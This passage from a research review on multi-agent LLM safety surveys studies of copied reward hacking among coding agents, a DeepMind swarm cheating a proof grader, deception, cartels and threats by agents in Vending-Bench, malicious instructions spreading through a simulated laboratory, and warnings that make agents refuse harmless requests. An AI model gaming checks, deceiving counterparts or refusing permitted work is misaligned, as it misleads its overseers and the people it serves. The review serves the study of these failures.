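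For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a flip can last, and for GPT-5 Mini, about 30% did. A temporary minority can therefore do permanent damage. Magistrali and Shani's security-alert populations likewise relapsed when the adversaries left and nobody replaced them. De Marzo and colleagues call a flipped group "misaligned", but they mean only that it has moved away from the opinion it would reach by itself, and their opinion pairs include tea and coffee.

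### Who talks to whom

In all these convention experiments, any agent could meet or see any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed 10,000 agents on networks. To avoid millions of language model calls, they used tables from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) that list how likely a model is to choose each word given each possible memory. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 on eleven pairs of words.

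When any two agents could meet, the typical minority needed to overturn the strong word ranged from 17% for GPT-4o to 44% for QwQ. When each agent had only four neighbours, GPT-4o needed 12% instead of 17%, and Phi-4 needed 13% instead of 29%. Llama needed more, 31% instead of 24%. Testing a population in which any two agents can meet may therefore overstate how robust it would be in use, though not for every model.

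The position of the committed agents mattered more. On a network where a few hubs have many neighbours, the median minority needed to tip the population was about 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when the experimenters placed them at random, and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. Going by the paper's figures on neighbours, the best-connected 2.5% of agents fill about 16% of the places in all conversations, and the least-connected 35% fill the same share to within a percentage point. Tipping therefore seems to depend on the minority's share of the conversation rather than its share of the members. De Marzo and colleagues similarly point out that agents that post more than others can make a minority look larger than it is.

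### Recognition, exclusion and adaptation

Agents in these models cannot learn how particular individuals behave. In the group games they could not see who had defected, in the naming game they were not told who their partner was, and De Marzo and colleagues gave every agent a new random name at each step. So an agent could not notice that the same few members always went against the group. If agents could notice this, they might discount those members, and a larger minority might be needed to tip the group. But they might not, since the persistent players in the Stag Hunt went on trusting a known liar.

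Agents also could not refuse a partner. Suppose that tit-for-tat players in the ten-player example could leave a partner that defected in the first round and spend the other nine rounds with one another. In a group with three permanent defectors, they would each score 261 instead of 207, only 9 points less than in a group with no defectors.

The committed agents and permanent defectors also never adapt. An attacker that could choose its position would take the hubs. With more than two conventions, it might also move the population in stages, and Passaro and colleagues note that such indirect routes change how difficult an attack is. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection can spread when players adapt. Three players that use tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect only in the tenth would score 280 each, against 261 for the other seven. The group loses only about 1% of its points at first, but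 the other players now have a reason to copy the three defectors. Once most players defect in the tenth round, a player can score more by starting to defect in the ninth.

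## A planted cheater among coding agents

In the naming game, a lone agent that never changed its letter usually failed to convert the rest. But a single example may be enough to spread a cheat if it shows other agents how to pass a check that has been blocking them. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether coding agents learn it from one another. The 17 experiments were preregistered, meaning that Vaid recorded each one's design and predictions beforehand. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

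### One test that correct code fails

The tasks come from ImpossibleBench, a collection of programming problems in which one of the visible tests requires a wrong answer. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) gives a simple example in which the agent has to write a function that recognises leap years, but one test requires the function to accept 1900, which was not a leap year.

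An honest agent can submit correct code that fails the faulty test, or it can stop and report the problem. A cheating agent adds a special case that returns the wrong answer the test expects for its input. Vaid's instructions forbade this in every condition and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record, a file of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The labels were the wrong way round, because a successful cheat was always accepted and correct code was always rejected. Agents also received a sentence explaining how the labelling worked.

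### Seeing a teammate's cheat

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents saw only honest work when nobody on their team had just cheated, and those teams may have had less tempting problems.

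Vaid therefore planted records in later experiments and changed one feature at a time. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time when the record contained no cheat and 96% of the time when it contained one accepted cheat. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Most of the increase came from the first accepted cheat, since two more raised the three rates only to 100%, 94% and 68%.

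The sentence about labels led GPT-5.6 Luna to cheat 44% of the time, even when it had not seen any cheating. Once agents learned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, they often decided on their own to cheat to make it pass. The table compares several conditions for this model, but they come from different experiments, so small differences mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
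|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label, and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The AI reviewer read each program instead of relying on the tests, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. If those agents had also read that passing code is accepted, they would have cheated at least as often without seeing the cheat, but if they had not, the rejected cheats raised cheating about fivefold. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

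An agent that had seen a cheat could also keep cheating after the example was gone. On a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so clearing the conversation removed most of the effect.

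### One cheater among 256

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the unlabelled code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted honest agents always submitted correct code, and the other 191 were ordinary agents.

On the first of two problems, 11% of ordinary agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. The share rose every round and reached 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, no ordinary agent cheated in 3,055 attempts, even though the planted cheater was present there too.

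Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly shuffled links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another. The experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

The planted cheater could have started only some of the cheating. At most six of the 191 agents (3%) could have seen its code in the first round, yet 11% cheated, so most of the first cheaters must have thought of it themselves. The 2% average for agents without a cheating neighbour understates this, because their rate in the first round was at least 8%.

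A companion experiment suggests why they cheated. Almost no agents cheated when the record was empty, even in teams of 256, but 14% did when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test. The planted honest agents may therefore have set off some of the cheating by visibly failing. Vaid's design had no networks with the honest agents but without the planted cheater, so it can't show how much of the 30% was due to the cheater.

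### Permission or method

A teammate's accepted cheat might spread because other agents take it as permission, or because it shows them a method that works. Vaid favours the first explanation but finds evidence for both.

The label experiments are the best evidence that agents copied the code because they thought it was permitted. The code was the same in each case, but agents copied it much more often when the record marked it as accepted than when the record marked it as rejected, gave it no label or showed that an audit had reversed the decision. Agents also gave this reason themselves. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision, so Vaid puts more weight on the label experiments.

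Vaid also used a probe on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained to recognise the internal activity that appears when the model reads that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

But the code had a large effect even without any sign of approval. With no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic check had marked as rejected. The code's source also mattered. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, while only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

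The two explanations are hard to separate because either kind of approval may substitute for the other. With the original record, 81 of 84 agents cheated. Removing only the labels reduced that to 74, and removing only the sentence reduced it to 68. Removing both would probably have a larger effect, so removing just one probably understates how much permission matters.

In two other studies, agents heard about a peer's cheating but didn't see its code, and the effects were much weaker. Ozer and colleagues ran 420 teams, each with three copies of one of seven models and a scripted teammate. The scripted teammate either announced that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did so, said that it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent. The cheating rate was 66.2% with the cheating teammate, 55.7% with the honest one and 62.9% with the silent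 one.

The honest example therefore changed the cheating rate more than the dishonest one. One reason may be that cheating was already common. Every agent had read that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and that it had already failed three times. Some models also had little room to change, because in earlier work by the same group two of the seven had never cheated and one had always cheated. A cheating teammate hardly increased cheating, but among agents that did cheat, those with a cheating teammate claimed more often that cheating was normal (13.7% against 3.4%).

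*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) followed an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The study asked three recent models to repair software without editing a protected test that no correct repair could pass. Some agents read that a peer had edited the test and that the edit had either gone unpunished or been blocked as a violation. These agents never edited the test in 104 attempts. Agents that read a forged message claiming that somebody had authorised the edit made three edits in 52 attempts.

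These numbers are small, but they fit the permission explanation, since a claim of authority influenced some agents and a peer's example influenced none. The strictest instructions explicitly ruled out treating a peer's behaviour as permission, but a peer's example also had no effect under a milder prompt without that clause.

### Warnings from honest agents

An honest agent could also influence the others. In teams with an unlabelled cheat in the record, a chat message naming the faulty test and repeating the rule reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. Messages from the cheater recommending its approach made no difference. In another experiment with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

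Warnings were much less effective once the system had approved the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled and 82% if it was accepted. The warning's placement may also matter. When an honest agent put a warning note in the record above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when the planted honest agents issued warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. The published counts imply that this result comes from comparing four networks with four others, all working on the same problem, so the evidence is weaker than the thousands of agents make it look. The effect is consistent with the results from small teams.

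Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before the system accepts anything. The experiments also suggest that telling agents when a test is known to be faulty is an easy partial fix. With a note saying so, GPT-4.1 copied the cheat 44% of the time instead of 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 32% instead of 61%. GPT-5.6 Luna still copied it 81% of the time, down from 95%.

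### Which models copy

GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 16,129 of Vaid's 20,111 agents. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite ordering. They used reinforcement learning to train small open models against a grader with known flaws, and some learned to cheat it. They then gave other models three to ten of a cheater's passing programs as reference material for different problems. A program counted as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often each model cheated after seeing ten references.

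| Model | Trick that resembled ordinary testing code | Trick with no apparent purpose in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two studies tested different versions of Claude, and the newer Opus 5 copied cheats far less than Opus 4.7. The cheats also differed. One was an exception for a single test input, which is plainly a cheat. The other looked like routine testing equipment, so a model might copy it without realising what it does. A model that refuses obvious cheats may therefore still pass on disguised ones.

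GPT-5.5 also cheated more often after failing. When Hu and colleagues let models revise failed programs and showed them the grader's error messages, GPT-5.5 produced a cheat 14.5% of the time after seeing three references and 24.9% after seeing ten. This situation is closer to Vaid's experiments, where an honest agent could run the tests but never pass them all. So the low rate for GPT-5.5 in the table doesn't mean that OpenAI's models resist cheating when they are stuck.

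The difficulty of the work also helps determine whether a cheat spreads or dies out. Suppose a small share *x* of a team's passing programs are cheats, and each new coder sees *k* passing programs. The chance that one of them is a cheat is about *kx*. If the coder then copies it with probability θ, and otherwise solves the problem honestly with probability *u*, the share of cheats among the next set of passing programs is about *kθx*/*u*. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

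*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

With five references and a 10% chance of copying, *R* is 0.625 if coders solve 80% of problems honestly, so a 4% share of cheats shrinks to 2.5%. If they solve only 25%, *R* is 2 and the share grows to 8%, because there is less honest work to dilute the cheats. In Vaid's tasks, honest code could never pass, so none of the accepted work was honest. The formula assumes that nobody cheats without an example, but in those tasks some coders did.

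Hu and colleagues tested whether cheating persisted after the original cheater had left, using chains of agents that each learned from the one before. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally made cheats less common. On hard problems, some chains kept cheating, and in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents one trick became more common. Code comments justifying the trick also became more frequent and more persuasive.

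When Llama-3.3-70B was given programs from the sixth agent in one such chain as references, it cheated in up to 38% of its failed cases. With programs from the original cheater, the rate was at most about 1%. A planted cheater's method can therefore persist after the cheater is gone, and later agents may spread it more effectively than the cheater did.

### A swarm with no planted cheater

Researchers usually plant the first cheat so that they can compare conditions, but in one swarm cheating emerged on its own. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in September 2026 in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They were studying how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro would collaborate on 71 mathematical conjectures written for a computer proof checker. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library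 that automatically published every accepted proof. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that any proof that bypassed the checks would be rejected.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the swarm had solved 37 problems within an hour when one agent discovered a flaw in the grader. Other agents found its accepted submissions in the library and worked out the method. After 27 minutes, the swarm had submitted false solutions to all 34 remaining problems. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, gives the paper's breakdown of how the agents responded:

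| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned others, reported the flaw or protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the flaw |

Only 14% of the swarm cheated, far below Vaid's 94%, but most agents never saw the cheat. Of the 38 that noticed it, 14 (37%) cheated. The rest might have faced more pressure to join in if the problems had lasted longer.

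The converts' reasons match both of Vaid's explanations and add a third, competition. They saw false proofs enter the library without any penalty, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". The library also contained the cheating method. Each problem closed as soon as an agent submitted an accepted solution, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. This makes the swarm a social dilemma, unlike Vaid's tasks, where an agent lost nothing when a teammate cheated.

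The whistleblowers acted without being told to. They audited the library, messaged colleagues, posted warnings and asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats. One boycotted the work, and several proposed repairs to the grader. But they could not remove false proofs or penalise anyone, and nobody was reading the organisers' feedback channel during the run. Vaid argues that their warnings also came too late, after the system had accepted the cheats. That is consistent with the team experiments, but the swarm's warnings had little time to work in any case.

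The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs, but the exact shares come from one run and depend on how quickly the problems ran out. Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing each flaw in the grader would not be enough, and that the agents also need ways to settle disputes and impose gradually stronger sanctions. They also point out that honest agents discovered the fraud through the same shared library that spread it, so cutting off communication would also have removed their means of detecting it.

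### Ideas that agents pass on

An operator's warning before any contact with the adversary may work better than a colleague's warning afterwards. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on to others. They gave one of six coding agents an idea to spread and allowed it only to send messages. They also ran chains in which agents met in pairs and forgot each conversation before the next, so an idea could survive only in files they had saved.

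Some ideas spread in both settings. Harmful ones spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with work to do were less susceptible than idle ones. The strongest protection was a short paragraph in an agent's standing instructions warning of self-spreading patterns of thought. It stopped nearly all transmission and remained effective when the researchers searched for messages that could get past it. Agents with the warning often persuaded the infected agent to delete the idea from its files.

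The same paragraph may not work as well against copied cheats. Copying a cheat makes a failing test pass, so it helps an agent with its task in a way that spreading an idea does not. A cheat also contains no request to pass it on, so an agent has less reason to be suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, strongly resisted self-spreading messages but copied the disguised trick in about three quarters of Hu and colleagues' cases.

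Agents in Vaid's teams and the DeepMind swarm had a rule against cheating, but they were not warned that colleagues might cheat or that the system might accept such work by mistake. Adding that warning to Vaid's instructions would directly test whether this simple defence also works there.

### Mixed populations over 15 days

Coding experiments last for a few rounds, but *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could vote on new laws and could die if they ran out of energy. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Two Gemini agents in the mixed town became persistent offenders, though nobody had planted them, and committed 216 of the town's 237 recorded thefts, assaults and arson attacks. The table gives such violations as a share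 of all actions.

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it, and that agents which follow the rules among their own kind can start breaking them in a mixed group. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Claude's increase consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one of its two agents. The much larger change was in Grok, which behaved better in the mixed town. Two heavy offenders did not turn the others into offenders, whereas in Vaid's teams one accepted cheat was often enough. Stealing from a neighbour may have been less useful to these agents than passing a test was to Vaid's.

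Counting only crimes also misses some of the harm. In the all-Claude town, which had no recorded crimes, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of deception, the most of any town. In most of them, an agent claimed to have no credits left while asking others for some. In the mixed town, none of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from a Claude agent.

All these figures come from one representative run per town. Emergence AI, which built the platform and also ran the study, repeated each set-up several times and says the general pattern held but the numbers varied. The mixed town had only two or three agents per model, and only three of its ten agents survived to the end, so a single unusual agent could change any of the rates in the table.

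## What it costs to guard against bad agents

The simplest defence in the coding experiments was a short warning, either in an agent's instructions or from a colleague. But an agent that expects bad colleagues may also refuse reasonable requests from good ones or disbelieve their true reports. In the matching game, the loss from extreme caution could be calculated exactly, and two honest agents that both prepared for the worst partner earned 3.75 points instead of 10. Language models don't calculate how cautious to be in this way, so only experiments can show how much cooperation they lose through caution and whether that loss is avoidable.

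### Warnings and vaccines in a laboratory

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven LLM agents. A manager hands out the work, and the others read the literature, plan experiments, analyse data or write code for a robot. Once the agents had begun a harmless research task, the experimenters sent one of them a malicious instruction that would wreck the laboratory if the robot carried it out. Agents that accepted the instruction often passed it on in their own words. The attacker sent only one message, so the experiment tests how malicious instructions spread more than the effect of a persistent adversary.

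The study compared four defences. Two were written warnings in every agent's instructions. The passive warning told agents to look out for suspicious requests, and the active one also told them to alert their colleagues. The other two were "vaccines", false memories that the experimenters placed at the start of each agent's history. Agents given the passive vaccine remembered receiving a malicious request and refusing it. Those given the active vaccine also remembered warning the others. The remembered requests were unrelated to the real attack. In one, the manager urgently wanted the laboratory's microscopes sent to an outside address.

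Each defence received two scores. System robustness is the share of runs, out of 36 for each model and defence, in which the laboratory survived. The experimenters measured agent cooperation in a separate test. They took 30 agents from the middle of ordinary work, gave each six odd but harmless requests, and counted how often they complied. The table gives both scores as percentages, with robustness first.

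| Model (2024 versions) | No defence | Passive warning | Active warning | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 / 92 | 72 / 80 | 67 / 88 | 94 / 97 | 81 / 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 / 64 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 43 | 94 / 64 | 92 / 63 |
| GPT-4o (May) | 81 / 98 | 94 / 68 | 92 / 74 | 78 / 97 | 97 / 97 |
| GPT-4o (August) | 81 / 92 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
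| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 92 | 69 / 64 | 81 / 78 | 50 / 91 | 86 / 91 |
| Average | 77 / 87 | 87 / 52 | 88 / 61 | 83 / 88 | 90 / 88 |

On average, all four defences made the laboratory safer, but only the warnings made agents much less cooperative. The contrast was clearest with the August version of GPT-4o. Each warning saved the laboratory every time but reduced compliance with harmless requests from 92% to 26% or 17%, depending on the warning. The passive vaccine also saved it every time, without reducing compliance. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, both warnings lowered cooperation and robustness, though the drop in robustness comes from only five to seven runs and could be chance.

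Whether guarding against bad agents harms cooperation therefore seems to depend on the kind of defence. A general warning gives an agent a reason to doubt every unusual message. A vaccine shows it one clearly malicious request, which may help it recognise other malicious requests without making it doubt harmless messages.

A warning can be worth using even if it makes agents refuse many harmless requests. For the August GPT-4o, the passive warning saved 19 more laboratories per 100 attacks and led agents to refuse 66 more of every 100 odd but harmless requests. If 100 such requests arrive for every attack, agents refuse about 340 more of them for each additional laboratory saved. That trade-off is worthwhile for a laboratory, though probably not for a travel agency.

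Both scores have weaknesses. A run counted as safe if it ended because the agents stopped talking or reached a message limit, so a team too suspicious to do any work would have perfect robustness. The cooperation score measures willingness to follow odd requests, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match how well a team works together. They used only 12 simple attack messages. An attacker who knew about the vaccines could write requests that looked nothing like the ones the agents remembered.

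### The liar and the lone witness

Agents also cooperate by believing what others report. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one test in which agents do worse if they believe too much and another in which they do worse if they believe too little.

In the first, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a source may be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a false one will eventually contradict an honest one. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' routing decisions fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally scored closer to a listener with perfect knowledge.

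The second test is a "hidden profile", a kind of problem that psychologists have long given to human groups. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two strengths of candidate A, and each knows one different strength of candidate B. Every agent sees two reasons to hire A and one to hire B, but together they have four reasons to hire B. They will choose correctly only if individual agents share what they alone know and the others give it enough weight.

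Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, about hiring, investments and property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Four agents voting by coin toss would have succeeded 31% of the time, counting ties as failures, so for most of these models the discussion helped little or not at all.

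One level of trust cannot suit both tests. Suppose three colleagues point one way and a fourth points the other, and an agent follows the fourth with probability *t*. The agent is right with probability 1 − *t* if the fourth is lying, and with probability *t* if the fourth is the only one who is correct. Raising *t* therefore helps in the second case exactly as much as it hurts in the first, and if the two cases are equally common, the agent is right half the time at every value of *t*.

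The agent can do better only if it has some way to tell liars from honest witnesses. Suppose it uses past reports to flag suspects, and this flags 80% of liars but also 10% of honest witnesses. If the agent follows everyone except the suspects, it is right 80% of the time with liars and 90% of the time with honest witnesses.

Both of Anthropic's tests contain a clue of this kind. The lying scout contradicts others about facts they can also see, while the lone witness reports a new fact that contradicts nothing the others have said. An agent could do well in both tests by accepting new facts from anyone it has not yet caught in a contradiction. Mythos 5 did well in both, scoring about 85% in each. This rule fails when a liar invents something nobody else could check, as the deceiver in *When Truth Is Distributed* did.

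The hidden-profile scores depend on more than trust, because a group also fails when an agent never mentions its decisive fact, which more trusting listeners would not fix. Anthropic also compared different models instead of making one model warier and running both tests again, so it has a sound argument that the tests conflict but has not measured the effect.

### Strangers in a simulated New York

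Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, changed their agents through training instead of warnings and measured the results. On a simplified map of New York, 150 ordinary agents tried to reach their destinations without passing billboards. Another 100 agents tried to earn advertising revenue by talking them into routes that passed billboards. No agent knew which kind it was talking to.

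All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After each round of journeys, the researchers labelled the agents' behaviour desirable or undesirable and trained both sides on the labelled behaviour. The table compares the untrained agents with the eighth version, which visited billboards least, and the tenth, which completed the most journeys.

| | Untrained | Eighth version | Tenth version |
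|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Visited a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Reached the destination without visiting a billboard | 17.3% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Followed helpful advice from ordinary agents | 11.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Followed an adversary's advice to visit a billboard | 6.6% | 6.1% | 7.3% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because the safest version was not the most successful. That version, the eighth, kept eight more agents away from billboards than the untrained agents did, but it completed two fewer journeys than they did and 19 fewer than the tenth version.

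This is weak evidence of a trade-off. Each version had only 150 ordinary agents, so a difference of eight could easily be chance. If greater safety meant fewer completed journeys, versions that completed more journeys should also have visited more billboards, but across all ten versions the two rates are almost unrelated (a correlation of about −0.1). The eighth version also had the most agents that achieved both aims.

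The advice figures are also evidence against a trade-off. Training made agents more willing to follow good advice and hardly changed how often they followed bad advice, so they became slightly better at telling the two apart. They still ignored at least 83% of the good advice in every version. Some of this may be because they didn't know which agents to trust, although agents that already had a good route would also have had little reason to change it.

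Agents rarely followed an adversary's advice immediately, but 56.6% of those that met an adversary only once still visited a billboard. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to delayed manipulation, in which an agent resists at first and goes off course later. But the score includes every billboard visit, even those on a route the agent would have chosen anyway. Running the same journeys without adversaries would show how many visits the adversaries caused. The adversaries were also training throughout, so the ordinary agents' defences could have improved somewhat even with a steady rate of visits.

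### Training a model not to be cheated

The warnings in the laboratory made agents less willing to help. In a simulated business, training that included resistance to adversarial agents seems to have made a model more willing to deceive.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can write to one another.

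Andon Labs, which runs both tests, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deceptive tactics to make money. They formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these tactics, Opus 4.8 used only price fixing, and less often than the earlier models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.7 was trained in "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed the training for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better but earned less, because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

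Anderson later gave a simpler version of the story in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Anderson writes that Claude began lying, forming cartels and threatening rivals in the Arena after Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents, and stopped when Anthropic dropped that training.

Anthropic's account is narrower. It discusses Vending-Bench 2 rather than the Arena, does not mention cartels, and says only that the training contributed to dishonesty. It also describes training in business skills and in resisting adversaries together, so readers can't tell which of the two did the harm. The training explains the cartels least well, since Opus 4.6 had formed them before Opus 4.7 existed and Opus 4.8 went on fixing prices after the change. (Anthropic mentions Opus 4.7 only as an example, so earlier models may have had similar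 training.) The link with lying is better supported, but Anthropic may have changed other things between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), suspects that removing the training also made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The system card confirms that Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to this than Opus 4.7 before Anthropic applied its safeguards, but does not attribute the difference to the removed training.

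Honesty explains only part of the lost income. Opus 4.8 also let its machine run empty and rewrote the same strategy notes about a hundred times per run. Andon Labs suspects that the model's long reasoning kept filling its working memory, which it then had to condense. The model did much better with a lower reasoning setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

A model can do well in this market without lying. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer, although it too joined price cartels. Anthropic said in May that it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest.

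Its next models suggest that this was difficult. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the June model as a step back towards the earlier ones. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Profit and deception returned together, but these results don't show what training produced them.

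One possible reason is that the skills overlap. To avoid overpaying a dishonest supplier, an agent has to doubt what it hears, hide how much it is willing to pay and threaten to go elsewhere. If training rewards only the final balance, it also rewards inventing a rival offer whenever that lowers the price. Anderson warns more generally that competitive training may teach agents to exploit others, and that learning to resist exploitation may make them more likely to keep their current goals and harder for people to correct.

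### Reputation, identity and courts

People also have to deal with liars and cheats, and they don't rely on individual judgement alone. Anthropic points out that people who manipulate others risk their reputations, and that courts discount the word of interested parties while protecting a lone witness. Such institutions let people trust strangers without becoming gullible. Agents have nothing equivalent yet. They don't lose standing when they cheat, they have no one to appeal to, and the agents they work with don't remember them.

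The gossip in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* and the vote on the outsider's catch in *Restitution Over Deterrence* both let agents keep cooperating with most of the group while dealing with offenders separately.

The Arena gives some evidence about deterrence, because agents there can report one another for unfair behaviour. In one run, an Opus 4.8 agent considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In another, an Opus 4.8 agent refused to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs notes that such refusals seemed to come from fear of consequences rather than ethics. This is mildly encouraging for institutions, since courts exist partly to restrain those who have no better motive for behaving well. But the first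 agent shows that this restraint lasts only while an agent believes that a rule exists and will be enforced.

Reputation also depends on stable identities. Suppose an agent gains $100 at once by breaking a truce, while a rival's continued trust is worth $20 a week. If the rival would never deal with the agent again, cheating loses money whenever more than five weeks remain. If the agent can return under a new name a week later, it loses only $20 and profits from cheating every time.

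Agents in the Arena wrote to one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Over the simulated year, Sol broke two agreements, Kimi K3 broke one and Claude Opus 5 broke 11. Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, so breaking agreements evidently did not hurt it enough to matter. But some of the broken agreements were probably price-fixing deals, and customers benefit when a cartel fails. A reputation system that rewarded agents for keeping every promise would also make cartels more stable.

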